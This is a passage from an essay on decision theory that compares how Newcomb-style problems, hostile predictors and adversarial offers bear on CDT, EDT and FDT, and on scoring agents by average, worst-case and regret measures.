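The author agreed that the two cases can't be separated, and gave an example. In "Mini Newcomb", the stakes are $1 and $1,000. In "Bloody Revenge", they are $1 million and $1 billion, and the result depends on what the agent would do in Mini Newcomb. An FDT agent that might be in either problem would take both boxes in Mini Newcomb, because one-boxing gains $999 if the problem really is Mini Newcomb but loses $1 billion if it is a test for Bloody Revenge. Two-boxing is better if Bloody Revenge is more than about a millionth as common as Mini Newcomb.

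So the second restriction protects FDT from Revenge, but it also makes FDT's answer to Newcomb's problem depend on which other problems might use the agent's response. If a fully informed FDT agent meets only Newcomb's problem and Revenge, it adopts whichever disposition does better on average, which is one-boxing when f is above 0.50025 and two-boxing otherwise.

The essay also argues that even if we allow deceived simulations, Revenge has no overall effect, because for every demon that rewards two-boxers, we can imagine a predictor that rewards one-boxers in the same way. In "Newcomb's Apology", the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if the agent would one-box in Newcomb's problem, and again everyone takes both boxes.

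| | Would one-box in Newcomb's problem | Would two-box in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Newcomb's Apology | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If Revenge and Apology are equally common, they cancel exactly, and one-boxers come out ahead because of Newcomb's problem itself. More generally, let n, r and a be how often the agent meets Newcomb's problem, Revenge and Apology. The one-boxing disposition pays when

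999,000n + 1,000,000a > 1,000,000r.

Revenge therefore has to outnumber Apology by almost as many cases as there are of Newcomb's problem before two-boxers come out ahead.

But how common each problem is depends on what predictors there are and what they want, just as it did for Newcomb's problem and Revenge, so the two needn't be equally common just because we can imagine both. The reader who thought that people reward trustworthiness more often than they punish it had a reason to expect more Apologies than Revenges, but the symmetry argument gives no such reason.

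Another, more basic objection to requiring honesty is that real agents get deceived. An employer might leave cash lying around to see whether a new employee hands it in. The employee thinks only the cash is at stake, when really their job is. One commenter on the essay thought that people could safely ignore problems involving simulations because they are unlikely to meet any. AI systems might well meet them, but the commenter saw no reason for those systems to assume that their beliefs about which problems they face are accurate. A theory of choice that requires this assumption may not help the agents that most need such a theory.

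The objection seems right about agents in general. Still, losing to a predictor that lies is poor evidence about how well someone reasons. The employee who keeps the cash was wrong about the facts, and perhaps morally wrong, but may have chosen sensibly given what they believed. Restricting the test to honest predictors lets us judge how agents reason from what they believe, but it ignores how well they notice that they are being tested.

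### Predictors with interests of their own

In 2026, the decision theorist Stuart Armstrong proposed treating many predictors as players in a game. He distinguishes *straight* predictors from *counterfactual* ones. A straight predictor forecasts what the agent will actually do and acts on the forecast without visibly changing the situation, as in the original Newcomb's problem. A counterfactual predictor acts on what the agent would do in a situation that may never arise, as in Parfit's Hitchhiker and the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem.

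Players do this in ordinary games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. People tend to reject very unequal offers, so proposers learn to make fairer ones. They act on a forecast of how the other player would respond to a greedy offer they never make. Armstrong argues that we can always redescribe a counterfactual predictor as a player of this kind, whose actions are the best response to its forecast.

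He applies this to Bomb, the case from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in which a note warns the agent of a bomb in Left. The original story doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw the note. If the predictor had to write the note before running the simulation, the note couldn't give the agent any information about the bomb, because the predictor hadn't yet decided whether to plant it. For the note to be informative, the predictor has to predict how the agent would respond to reading it.

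The commitment post, *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment*, makes the same repair in a version it calls Bomb\*. The boxes are transparent, and Omega plants a bomb in Left if he predicts that the agent would choose Right on seeing one there. Right contains a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up, which replaces the $100 cost.

The repair matters because most people would take Right if they saw a bomb in Left, and Left if they saw that it was empty. If the predictor tests their response to a bomb, she plants one and they pay $100. If she tests their response to an empty box, she doesn't plant one and they pay nothing. FDT's followers pay less than these people only when the predictor tests the response to a bomb.

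Armstrong compares this version to ransomware. An extortionist can encrypt a company's data, which corresponds to planting the bomb. The company can pay $100 to get its data back, or refuse and suffer a large loss. A refusal also hurts the extortionist, who has wasted his effort and may attract the police. So he first predicts whether the company would pay, and attacks only if it would.

Armstrong changes Bomb only by adding this cost, which gives the predictor a reason to spare people who would take Left. A company that always refuses will almost never be attacked, but once in a trillion trillion times the extortionist makes a mistake and the company loses its data. Like FDT's defenders, Armstrong regards this as an acceptable consequence of a good policy, but he doesn't think the word "rational" settles whether we should judge the policy or the one bad outcome. Game theorists have long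 had the same dispute about commitments that no longer benefit the people who made them.

Whether refusing would deter the extortionist depends on his interests. Suppose he gains $100 if the company pays and loses $25 if it refuses, and he knows only that it would pay with probability q. He attacks when 100q > 25(1 − q), or when q is above 0.2, so the company is safe from him if its probability of refusing is above 80%. If he lost nothing when the company refused, he would attack whenever there was any chance of payment. If he were working for a competitor who wanted the data destroyed, he might attack even a company that was certain to refuse.

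This is a better reason to distinguish Newcomb's problem from Revenge than the claim that only one of them is fair. An employer gains by trusting people who won't cheat, so it is easy to see why somebody would reward a disposition like one-boxing. It is harder to think of anyone who would gain by paying people to be untrustworthy elsewhere, although a criminal gang might.

However, Armstrong's proposal does not by itself exclude any predictor. If we can redescribe any counterfactual predictor as a player, we can redescribe Schwarz's demon as one by supposing that she enjoys enriching two-boxers, so we still have to decide which interests are realistic. Armstrong also proposes a pragmatic version of FDT for such problems, and accepts that an Omega could defeat this version by rewarding it for choosing its second-best option.

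The comparison with ransomware doesn't remove the need for honesty either. In Bomb, an agent who would take Left has to be certain that the story is true, even while looking at a bomb that, according to the story, it had almost no chance of seeing. Suppose the agent initially thinks there is a one in a million chance that the story is false, and that if it is false, there would be a bomb in Left half the time, whatever the agent was going to do. A policy of taking Left then carries about a one in two million chance of burning to death. This is better than paying $100 only if burning to death is no worse than losing $200 million, whereas without the doubt the figure was $10²⁶. An FDT agent with even this small doubt might sensibly take Right.

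The agent would also take Right if the predictor wanted to hurt it. Such a predictor would reverse the rule and plant the bomb in Left when she expected the agent to choose Left, so an agent that predictably took Left would die. Taking Right costs $100 whatever the predictor foresees, so an agent that knows nothing about her motives can still limit its loss to $100.

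## How can agents be scored when the predictor is hostile?

We can't score agents by asking which one does at least as well as the rest in every problem, because the targeted problems ensure that none does. We can still score an agent by its average result over a weighted collection of problems, by the worst result it allows, or by its *regret*, which is the gap between what it earned and what the best alternative in a comparison set would have earned. In Bomb, the worst result for an agent that takes Right is a loss of $100, whatever the predictor wants.

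### Averages depend on the weights

We could first try a standard that is weaker than beating every other agent and doesn't require weighting the environments. An agent's policy is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), called this a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal. But Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, so the condition rules out no policy.

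The proof uses a "buddy environment". Suppose policy B did at least as well as policy A in every environment and better in at least one. Then A and B must act differently after some history h. The buddy environment reproduces h, then gives a reward of 1 in every later round if the agent's first act after h matches A's, and 0 otherwise. A gets more reward than B there, which contradicts the assumption. The environment only has to store one history and one act, so a computer can run it even if no computer could run A.

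This environment contains no predictor and gives all agents the same reward for the same behaviour, so we can't dismiss it as unfair. An agent that never does anything is Pareto optimal too, because some environment rewards doing nothing. To rank agents, we have to assign a weight to each environment.

Giving every possibility equal weight doesn't help. Suppose an agent has to guess a string of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and we count every possible string equally. After any sequence of digits, half of the strings that fit it continue with a 0 and half with a 1. So every method of guessing is right half the time on average, including a method that looks for patterns and then bets against them.

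This is a simple case of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and others have proved for machine learning and for search, where an algorithm looks for the best of many options by trying them one at a time. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) describes two scientists who test the same prediction methods on held-back data. One scientist then uses the method that performed best, and the other uses the one that performed worst. If we count all possible patterns in the world equally, the second scientist predicts new cases as well as the first.

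Wolpert uses the uniform distribution to show that an algorithm's success comes from how well it matches the distribution of problems it meets. He doesn't think we should count all problems equally. But anyone who prefers the first scientist has to say something about *which* distribution is the real one. Saying that it isn't uniform is not enough, because as many non-uniform distributions favour the second scientist as favour the first.

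Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, describe exactly when all search algorithms have the same average performance. When the problems are weighted equally, this happens if and only if the set of problems is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling the values among the options always gives another problem in the set. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be in any of ten boxes, every order of opening them is equally good. If the prize is never in box 10, shuffling can put it there, which gives a problem outside the set, and agents that leave box 10 until last do better. Igel and Toussaint report that very few sets of problems are closed under permutation, and that the sets people care about in practice probably aren't.

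So we need to weight environments unequally, and the obvious proposal is to give simple ones more weight. Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent, does this by maximising its average reward over all computable environments, each weighted according to the length of the shortest program that produces it. But program length depends on the programming language, and Leike and Hutter show that the choice of language can reverse the ranking of agents.

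Suppose AIXI, with the weights from one language, begins with act *a*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one environment gives a reward of 0 forever to any agent that begins with *a* and 1 forever to any other agent. A legitimate set of weights can assign 0.999 to this environment and divide the remaining 0.001 among all the others. Under these weights, the original AIXI agent scores at most 0.001, and any agent that begins differently scores at least 0.999. By a similar construction, any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

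Prediction is less sensitive to the weights than action is. Someone using Solomonoff's method, which also favours short programs, to predict a computable sequence makes only a limited number of extra mistakes if they switch language. Action is more sensitive because a single wrong act can close off everything that would have come later. An agent whose initial weights make a harmless act look disastrous also avoids it, and so never finds out that it was harmless. One could require a language that is easy to translate into some standard language, but somebody would still have to choose the standard.

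Whether one-boxers do better on average depends on how often agents meet each kind of predictor. If agents meet only Newcomb's problem and Newcomb's Revenge, Newcomb's problem must make up at least slightly more than half of the cases for one-boxers to come out ahead. An average is also a usable score only if every agent faces the same mixture of problems, so it can't be used when the predictor tailors the game to each agent.

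### Guaranteeing a minimum

A worst-case score, the security level described earlier, needs no weights. If a hostile predictor has hidden $1 million in one of two boxes, an agent that tosses a secret coin to choose between them has a security level of $500,000.

Scoring agents by their worst case requires a list of possible environments. As Leike and Hutter point out, one computable environment gives a reward of 0 forever, whatever the agent does. If the list includes that environment, every agent has the same worst case and so gets the same score. Whoever designs the test has to exclude enough environments that caution can improve an agent's worst case.

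*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor set out in 2020, is an attempt to build a theory of learning on worst cases. It treats some uncertainty in the ordinary way, with probabilities, and the rest as *Knightian* uncertainty, where the agent has no basis for assigning probabilities. In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, reported what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It chooses in three steps:

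1. For each policy it might follow, it works out the expected reward under every hypothesis it considers possible.
2. It gives the policy the lowest of these figures.
3. It follows the policy whose lowest figure is highest.

When the agent learns something, it keeps a record of what its policy would have earned in the possibilities it has now ruled out, so that its later choices stay consistent with the plan it would have made at the start. If it has only one hypothesis, this reduces to ordinary Bayesian reasoning. In four test problems with a single hypothesis, its results matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

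In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two slot machines. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly hostile mechanism could reset both probabilities every round. The agent always chose the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4 a round, against 0.3 for the first. It would keep doing so even if the first had paid better for a long time, because a hostile mechanism could be luring it into switching. Always choosing the second machine loses at most 0.3 a round on average compared with the first (0.7 against 0.4), while always choosing the first can lose 0.5 compared with the second (0.8 against 0.3).

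The comparison with Bayesian agents is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The Bayesian agents in this experiment were certain of particular probabilities, so some chose the first machine. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with its belief spread evenly over the allowed range would have chosen the second machine too.

In another experiment, one machine gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the 0.7 machine also had some chance of making the agent lose 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to the world being risky. The Bayesian agents in the table chose whichever machine had the higher expected reward. Regret here is the agent's expected loss compared with someone who knew everything about the world.

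| Share of worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The cautious agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right expectations and far better than one with badly wrong expectations. But when nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. In a safe world, each choice of the worse machine adds 0.4 to regret, so a regret of 39.6 equals 99 such choices.

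Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the closed one. The agent could choose to take one box with any probability p. A predictor with accuracy α read p from the agent's policy and forecast one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The expected payoff is therefore

10[p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p).

This rises with p when 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55. Lewis's formula, (1 + r)/2, gives the same threshold when the smaller prize is a tenth of the larger. The agent took one box whenever the accuracy was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below. At an accuracy of 0.9, one-boxing averages $9 and two-boxing $2.

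We can learn little from this result about hostile predictors or about learning. The predictor applied one fixed rule to everybody. The experimenters gave the agent the whole payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. It also had no uncertainty left, so looking for the worst case made no difference. The agent took one box because it compared whole policies and knew that the forecast depended on the policy. According to the paper, an agent that follows EDT would also take one box here.

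The method has so far worked only on small problems with a few possible outcomes, where the agent's choice doesn't affect the situation it faces next. Its regret also grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its performance doesn't get closer to the fully informed agent's over time.

### Regret

Comparing an agent with someone who knows everything is hopeless when the predictor is hostile. People who study *online learning*, in which an agent makes a long series of choices and sees the result of each, usually compare the agent with a few simple alternatives instead.

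The standard example has T rounds. In each, the agent guesses 0 or 1, and an adversary then reveals the correct answer. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019), a textbook, considers an agent that doesn't randomise. The adversary can simulate the agent and always make the opposite answer correct, so the agent is wrong T times. A guesser that always says 0 and another that always says 1 make T mistakes between them, because exactly one of them is wrong in each round. The better of the two therefore makes at most T/2 mistakes, so the agent's regret relative to that guesser is at least T/2.

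Abstaining in some rounds doesn't help a deterministic agent. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (2020) considers an agent that can take a loss of c instead of guessing. If the agent is deterministic, the adversary knows when it will abstain and makes the better simple guesser right in those rounds, so the agent's regret over T rounds is still at least cT/2.

An agent that randomises can do much better. One method, *multiplicative weights*, starts each simple guesser with a weight of 1. In each round, the agent copies one guesser at random, with probability proportional to its weight. It then multiplies the wrong guesser's weight by e^(−η), where η is a small positive number.

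To see how well this works, let M be the agent's expected number of mistakes and L the number made by the better guesser. If the agent is wrong with probability p in some round, the total weight after that round is multiplied by 1 − p + p·e^(−η). A standard inequality, Hoeffding's lemma, says that this is at most e^(−ηp + η²/8). The total starts at 2, so after T rounds it is at most 2e^(−ηM + Tη²/8). But it can't be less than the weight of the better guesser alone, which is e^(−ηL). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

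M − L ≤ (ln 2)/η + Tη/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln 2 / T), where it equals √((T ln 2)/2). For 10,000 rounds, this minimum is about 59, and each mistake reduces a guesser's weight by 2.3 percent.

*Efficient and Optimal Fixed-Time Regret with Two Experts* (Greenstreet, Harvey and Sanches Portella, 2022) gives the general limit on regret for n guessers over T rounds as √((T/2) ln n). For two guessers, Thomas Cover found a method in 1967 with a smaller limit of √(T/2π) + 1/2, or about 40 in 10,000 rounds, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant.

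The adversary may know the agent's method and its exact probabilities in every round, but it must fix the answer before seeing the agent's current random draw. Otherwise, the agent is wrong in all 10,000 rounds again. According to *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023), only randomised learners can keep their regret from growing in proportion to the number of rounds, although randomising at best halves the number of mistakes.

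An agent with a regret of 59 can still guess badly. The adversary can always choose the answer that the agent is less likely to give, which makes the agent wrong at least half the time. Its regret stays low because neither simple guesser does much better against such an adversary. The method helps when the adversary turns out not to be hostile. If the answer is 1 in every round, the agent makes at most 59 mistakes, while tossing a coin would produce about 5,000.

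The three scores therefore treat the following methods quite differently. The figures are expected mistakes in 10,000 rounds.

| Method | Average over all strings, equally weighted | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 1 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Toss a coin | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Multiplicative weights | 5,000 | At most 5,059 | At most 59 |

Average scores don't distinguish between the methods. Randomising improves the worst-case score, but the coin does slightly better on this measure than the agent that learns. Only scoring by regret substantially rewards the learning agent for noticing that its opponent isn't hostile.

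### When payoffs respond to the agent's policy

In the guessing game, the adversary's answer in one round needn't depend on what the agent did in earlier ones. Many predictors do respond to the agent's past behaviour, and regret can then be badly misleading, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) explain in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Ordinary regret compares the agent with an impossible alternative, someone who acts differently while the adversary keeps reacting to what the agent actually did.

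They propose *policy regret* instead, which compares the agent's result with what it would have got if it had followed the alternative from the beginning and the adversary had reacted to that. Write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t after the acts x₁ to xₜ. An agent that acted a₁, a₂ and so on has the following regret for not always choosing y:

ordinary regret: the sum of fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y)

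policy regret: the sum of fₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) − fₜ(y, …, y).

To see the difference, suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem T times against a predictor that expects it to repeat its last choice. In any round, if we hold the contents of the closed box fixed, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. So an agent that takes one box in N of the rounds has an ordinary regret of $1,000 × N. But if it had taken one box every time, it would have earned about $999,000 more for each of the other T − N rounds, and that is its policy regret. Over a hundred rounds:

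| | Earns | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | About $100 million | $100,000 | $0 |
| Always takes both | About $1 million | $0 | About $99 million |

Ordinary regret changes only the agent's act and holds the contents of the box fixed, as causal decision theorists do in the one-shot problem. Policy regret lets the contents change too. Choosing between these scores therefore means choosing an answer to Newcomb's problem, although the answer is less controversial when the game is repeated, because today's choice causes tomorrow's forecast.

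An agent can even reduce its ordinary regret by provoking the adversary. Suppose the adversary always responds to a certain act by making every option as bad as possible in the next round. An agent that keeps choosing that act does terribly, but its regret stays small because all the alternatives do terribly too. Arora and colleagues say such an agent is only learning "how to make its competitors look bad."

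No agent can guarantee low policy regret against every adversary, however. Suppose an agent has two options, and y is the one it is more likely to choose first. If the agent chooses y in the first round, the adversary makes it lose 1 in every later round, whatever it does. Otherwise, the agent never loses anything. Over T rounds, the agent's expected loss is at least about T/2, while always choosing the other option would lead to no loss. The agent's ordinary regret is zero, because both options carry the same loss in each round. Randomising can't prevent this, since the adversary only has to see the first choice after the agent has made it.

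That adversary never stops punishing a past act. If an adversary instead ignores what happened more than m rounds ago, an agent can keep its policy regret low by choosing in blocks, repeating the same act for many more than m rounds before choosing again. Only the first m rounds of each block still reflect the previous act, so the rest show how the adversary responds to the new one. When the agent has a fixed number of options and sees only the results of its own choices, its policy regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T^(2/3), so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

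Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) that sometimes no agent can keep both ordinary regret and policy regret low. In their example, a player whose last two acts were identical earns 1/2 for repeating that act and 1 for switching. A player whose last two acts differed earns 0. Someone who never switches earns 1/2 a round but has an ordinary regret of 1/2 a round, because a switch in any single round would have earned 1. Their claim that a player with low ordinary regret must earn very little isn't true of these payoffs, because playing A twice, then B twice, and so on also averages 1/2 and leaves no regret of either kind. But the repeated Newcomb's problem does support their overall conclusion, because ordinary regret there is low only if N is close to zero, and policy regret is low only if N is close to T.

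They also show that this conflict disappears in games between two self-interested players who both use suitable learning methods. The methods have to be *stable*, which means that a player's behaviour would change only slightly if the opponent had made a few different moves. Multiplicative weights is stable. An opponent that reacts so little can't punish one choice forever, so an agent with low ordinary regret also has low policy regret.

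### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) argue in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that rational agents needn't minimise regret. They use a small game, the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which an agent chooses between two options. The safe option pays 1/2 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, chooses the safe option, and 0 otherwise.

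A deterministic agent can never get the 1. If it takes the safe option, it gets 1/2 and could see that the other option held 1. If it takes the other option, it gets nothing. No agent in this game can do what the standard theory of rational choice requires. The theory assumes that an agent knows everything that follows from its information, so the agent would know what both options are worth and take the better one, but whichever option it takes, the other is worth more.

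Suppose the agent plays T rounds and takes the safe option in N of them, earning N/2. If we hold the payoffs fixed, always taking the safe option would have earned T/2, and always taking the other option would have earned N. The agent's ordinary regret is the larger of these two totals minus N/2.

| Deterministic agent | Earns | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe option | T/2 | T/2 | 0 |
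| Takes it half the time | T/4 | T/4 | T/4 |
| Never takes it | 0 | T/2 | T/2 |

Ordinary regret is always at least T/4, and the agent can get it that low only by giving up half of what it could have earned.

If the agent can toss coins that the environment can't predict, it can bring its ordinary regret per round down to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that artificial agents can nearly always do this in practice, but they don't think a theory of rationality should depend on it. They also describe a version of Newcomb's problem where randomising doesn't solve the difficulty. Let p be the agent's probability of choosing the first option. That option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more than the first. An agent that always chooses the first option earns 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4. Always choosing the second brings regret down to zero, but the agent then earns only 1/4, the lowest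 amount possible for any value of p.

Their alternative uses only the rewards the agent really receives. In each round, the agent makes a choice and also estimates the reward it will get. It considers a set of *hypotheses*, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a certain reward for taking it. A *boundedly rational inductive agent* is one that meets two conditions:

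- In the long run, its estimates are no higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if, in those tests, the total reward falls further and further short of what the hypothesis promised.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis recommends the safe option and promises a reward of 1/2. The safe option always pays that amount, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. From some point on, the agent's estimate of its own reward is therefore at least 1/2. Its rewards have to match its estimates, and the other option pays nothing when the agent takes it, so the agent must take the safe option in almost every round. It will still try the other option occasionally because some hypothesis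 promises more for it, but the agent never receives the promised reward.

The same reasoning shows that if, in every round t, the agent can easily identify an option that would yield a reward of at least Lₜ if chosen, then its long-run average reward is at least the average of the Lₜ. Similarly, if an option's rewards are random, or only look random to anyone with the agent's computing power, the agent learns to get at least their average. It would learn to prefer a certain 0.6 to a bet on a remote binary digit of π. In Newcomb's problem it learns to take one box, because the hypothesis that doing so yields the million turns out to be correct.

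Unlike AIXI, such an agent can be built. Oesterheld and colleagues describe one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it estimates, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives whatever reward the agent gets. Hypotheses that overestimate rewards run out of money, although a small allowance lets them bid again occasionally. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, and diagonalisation shows that this is unavoidable. If the agent were as fast as they are, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different action and estimate the maximum reward for it, and the agent would never test that hypothesis.

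The guarantee holds only in the long run, so it doesn't cover a single encounter with a hostile predictor, or even the first thousand. It also covers only the reward in the current round, so an agent can meet both conditions and still lose forever to the adversary that punishes its first choice.

In a repeated version of the spiteful game, where the predictor always puts the million in the box that the agent won't open, neither box guarantees anything. An agent that earned nothing forever would count as boundedly rational as long as its estimates fell to zero, because any hypothesis that predicted more would fail its tests. The agent would still do badly on ordinary regret, since one of the boxes must have held the million at least half the time. But in Ahmed's Random Coin, the agent can also buy a coin toss that Death can't foresee. Buying it is worth $499 on average, so a boundedly rational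 agent that played repeatedly would learn to do so.

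## What can be learned from a predictor that is actively hostile?

If no coin is for sale, every predictable agent earns nothing in the spiteful game, however long it plays. Two commenters on *The Unexpected Clanging*, a puzzle in which Omega makes every estimate wrong, disagreed about whether such problems are worth studying. One thought they were obviously unsolvable and asked to move on to more interesting questions. The other replied that Omega is an extreme version of what people do all the time when they guess one another's decisions, weakly and with many mistakes. A theory that assumes nobody can predict decisions is slightly wrong wherever somebody can, and the error is easier to see in an extreme case.

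The first commenter answered that the two situations have little in common. Omega's victim knows about the prediction but is too weak a predictor to do anything about it. Someone whose colleague has a rough idea of their habits usually doesn't know about the prediction, but could anticipate it if they bothered to. The other commenter agreed that people can do this by intuition, but pointed out that a formal procedure built on the assumption that nobody predicts it can't.

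I think each of them is partly right. In the spiteful game, a predictor that is right with probability a leaves the agent with (1 − a) × $1,000,000 on average. That is $500,000 if the predictor is guessing, $450,000 if it is right 55 percent of the time, $250,000 at 75 percent, and nothing at 100 percent. The loss grows in proportion to the predictor's accuracy, so weak and perfect prediction belong to the same subject. An agent can escape a colleague's guess by breaking a habit or tossing a coin, but neither helps against an Omega that foresees the toss. Against that Omega, all procedures score the same, so the score can't show that any of them is mistaken.

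### When a loss is informative

A loss to a hostile predictor tells us something about a procedure when some other implementable procedure, facing the same treatment, avoids the loss.

"The same treatment" means that the predictor must also try to predict the rival. In Skalse's problem, an agent that follows YDT earns more than one that follows XDT, but the comparison doesn't count because the boxes were filled according to XDT's choice both times. By contrast, an agent in the spiteful game that decides by tossing a secret coin averages $500,000 whatever the predictor does, so an agent that has such a coin and doesn't use it loses money it could have kept.

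Whether a loss is avoidable also depends on how we score the agent. Nobody can give a correct estimate in the Clanging puzzle, but an agent can avoid nearly all of the expected Brier loss by reporting a very small number.

Passing this test doesn't make the rival a better procedure overall. A procedure that rejects every offer can't be swindled, but it also misses every good deal. We also need to ask whether an agent could avoid the loss without doing much worse in other situations.

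### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a hostile predictor that passes the test. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one of them or neither. Yesterday, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she predicted he wouldn't buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75. The buyer has no coin whose result she can't predict. His profit is as follows:

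| | Seller predicted box 1 | Seller predicted box 2 | Seller predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys box 1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buys box 2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys is empty with probability 0.75, so it contains 0.25 × $3, or $0.75, on average. The box costs $1, so he loses an average of $0.25 by buying it. If he buys nothing, he loses nothing. EDT therefore recommends declining, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think that FDT and other theories that take one box in Newcomb's problem do too.

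A buyer who follows CDT uses the same probabilities for the contents of the boxes whichever act he is considering. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. Box 1 is full unless she predicted box 1, so he thinks it is full with probability 1 − p₁. For box 2 the figure is 1 − p₂. Together these come to

(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) = 1 + p₀,

which is at least 1. So he must think that at least one of the boxes is full with probability 1/2 or more. Buying that box has an expected value of at least ½ × $3 − $1, or $0.50, which is better than declining. He therefore buys a box, whatever his exact probabilities are.

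Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box he bought is probably empty. He could have foreseen this, but it wouldn't have helped him choose. If he had been about to buy the other box, he would have expected that one to be empty, and if he had been about to decline, he would have thought the seller had probably predicted this and filled both.

A program that consists of the instruction "buy nothing" keeps its money against the same seller, so the loss is avoidable. Over a thousand offers, the CDT buyer ends up about $250 poorer than this program. Avoiding the loss doesn't require turning down good offers. If the seller were right only 60 percent of the time, a purchased box would contain $1.20 on average, and an EDT buyer would buy one. CDT and EDT disagree about this offer only when the seller is right more than two-thirds of the time.

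### What is special about a voluntary loss

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that someone can always reward agents simply for using another theory, but they argue that a voluntary loss is different. The CDT buyer loses money even though he could have declined to buy and kept all of it.

Problems that reward users of another theory provide no general method for causing such losses. No method could work on every procedure, because a procedure that declines every offer can't lose money. The seller could fill both boxes for such a procedure, which would then miss a profit of $2 but lose no money. In the terms used earlier, the buyer's security level is $0, and CDT leads him to a worse result on average than he could have guaranteed.

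This also makes the case harder to dismiss than Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers can't complain that the seller rewards irrationality, as they do about Newcomb's predictor, because people who decline leave with what they had. The CDT buyer also can't reply, as Lewis did, that the better result was never available to him. He can say that the other box probably held $3, but a predictable buyer can't reliably choose the full box.

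Unlike Newcomb's problem, the Adversarial Offer makes a profit for the seller, so anyone who can predict CDT buyers has a reason to set it up. That makes it a practical concern even for someone who thinks two-boxing is a mistake but is content to follow CDT because nobody is likely to meet Newcomb's predictor. A seller couldn't profit from Newcomb's problem in the same way, because a causal decision theorist expects to find the closed box empty and so wouldn't pay more than $1,000 to play.

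### A certain loss

A defender of CDT could object that the buyer loses only "in expectation", and that the dispute is about which expectation he should use. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that turns the expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, the buyer can pay her $0.20 not to make the offer. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

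If he follows CDT, he knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays the $0.20. This guarantees that he loses money, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. The seller doesn't need to predict whether he will pay on Monday.

Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. One might object that this isn't a proper one because the seller knows more than the buyer. To remove that advantage, someone else could make the prediction, fill the boxes and hand them to the seller, who never looks inside.

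Paying on Monday is sensible for the buyer, given what he will do on Tuesday. An agent who followed EDT on Monday and knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay. The problem comes from CDT's advice on Tuesday.

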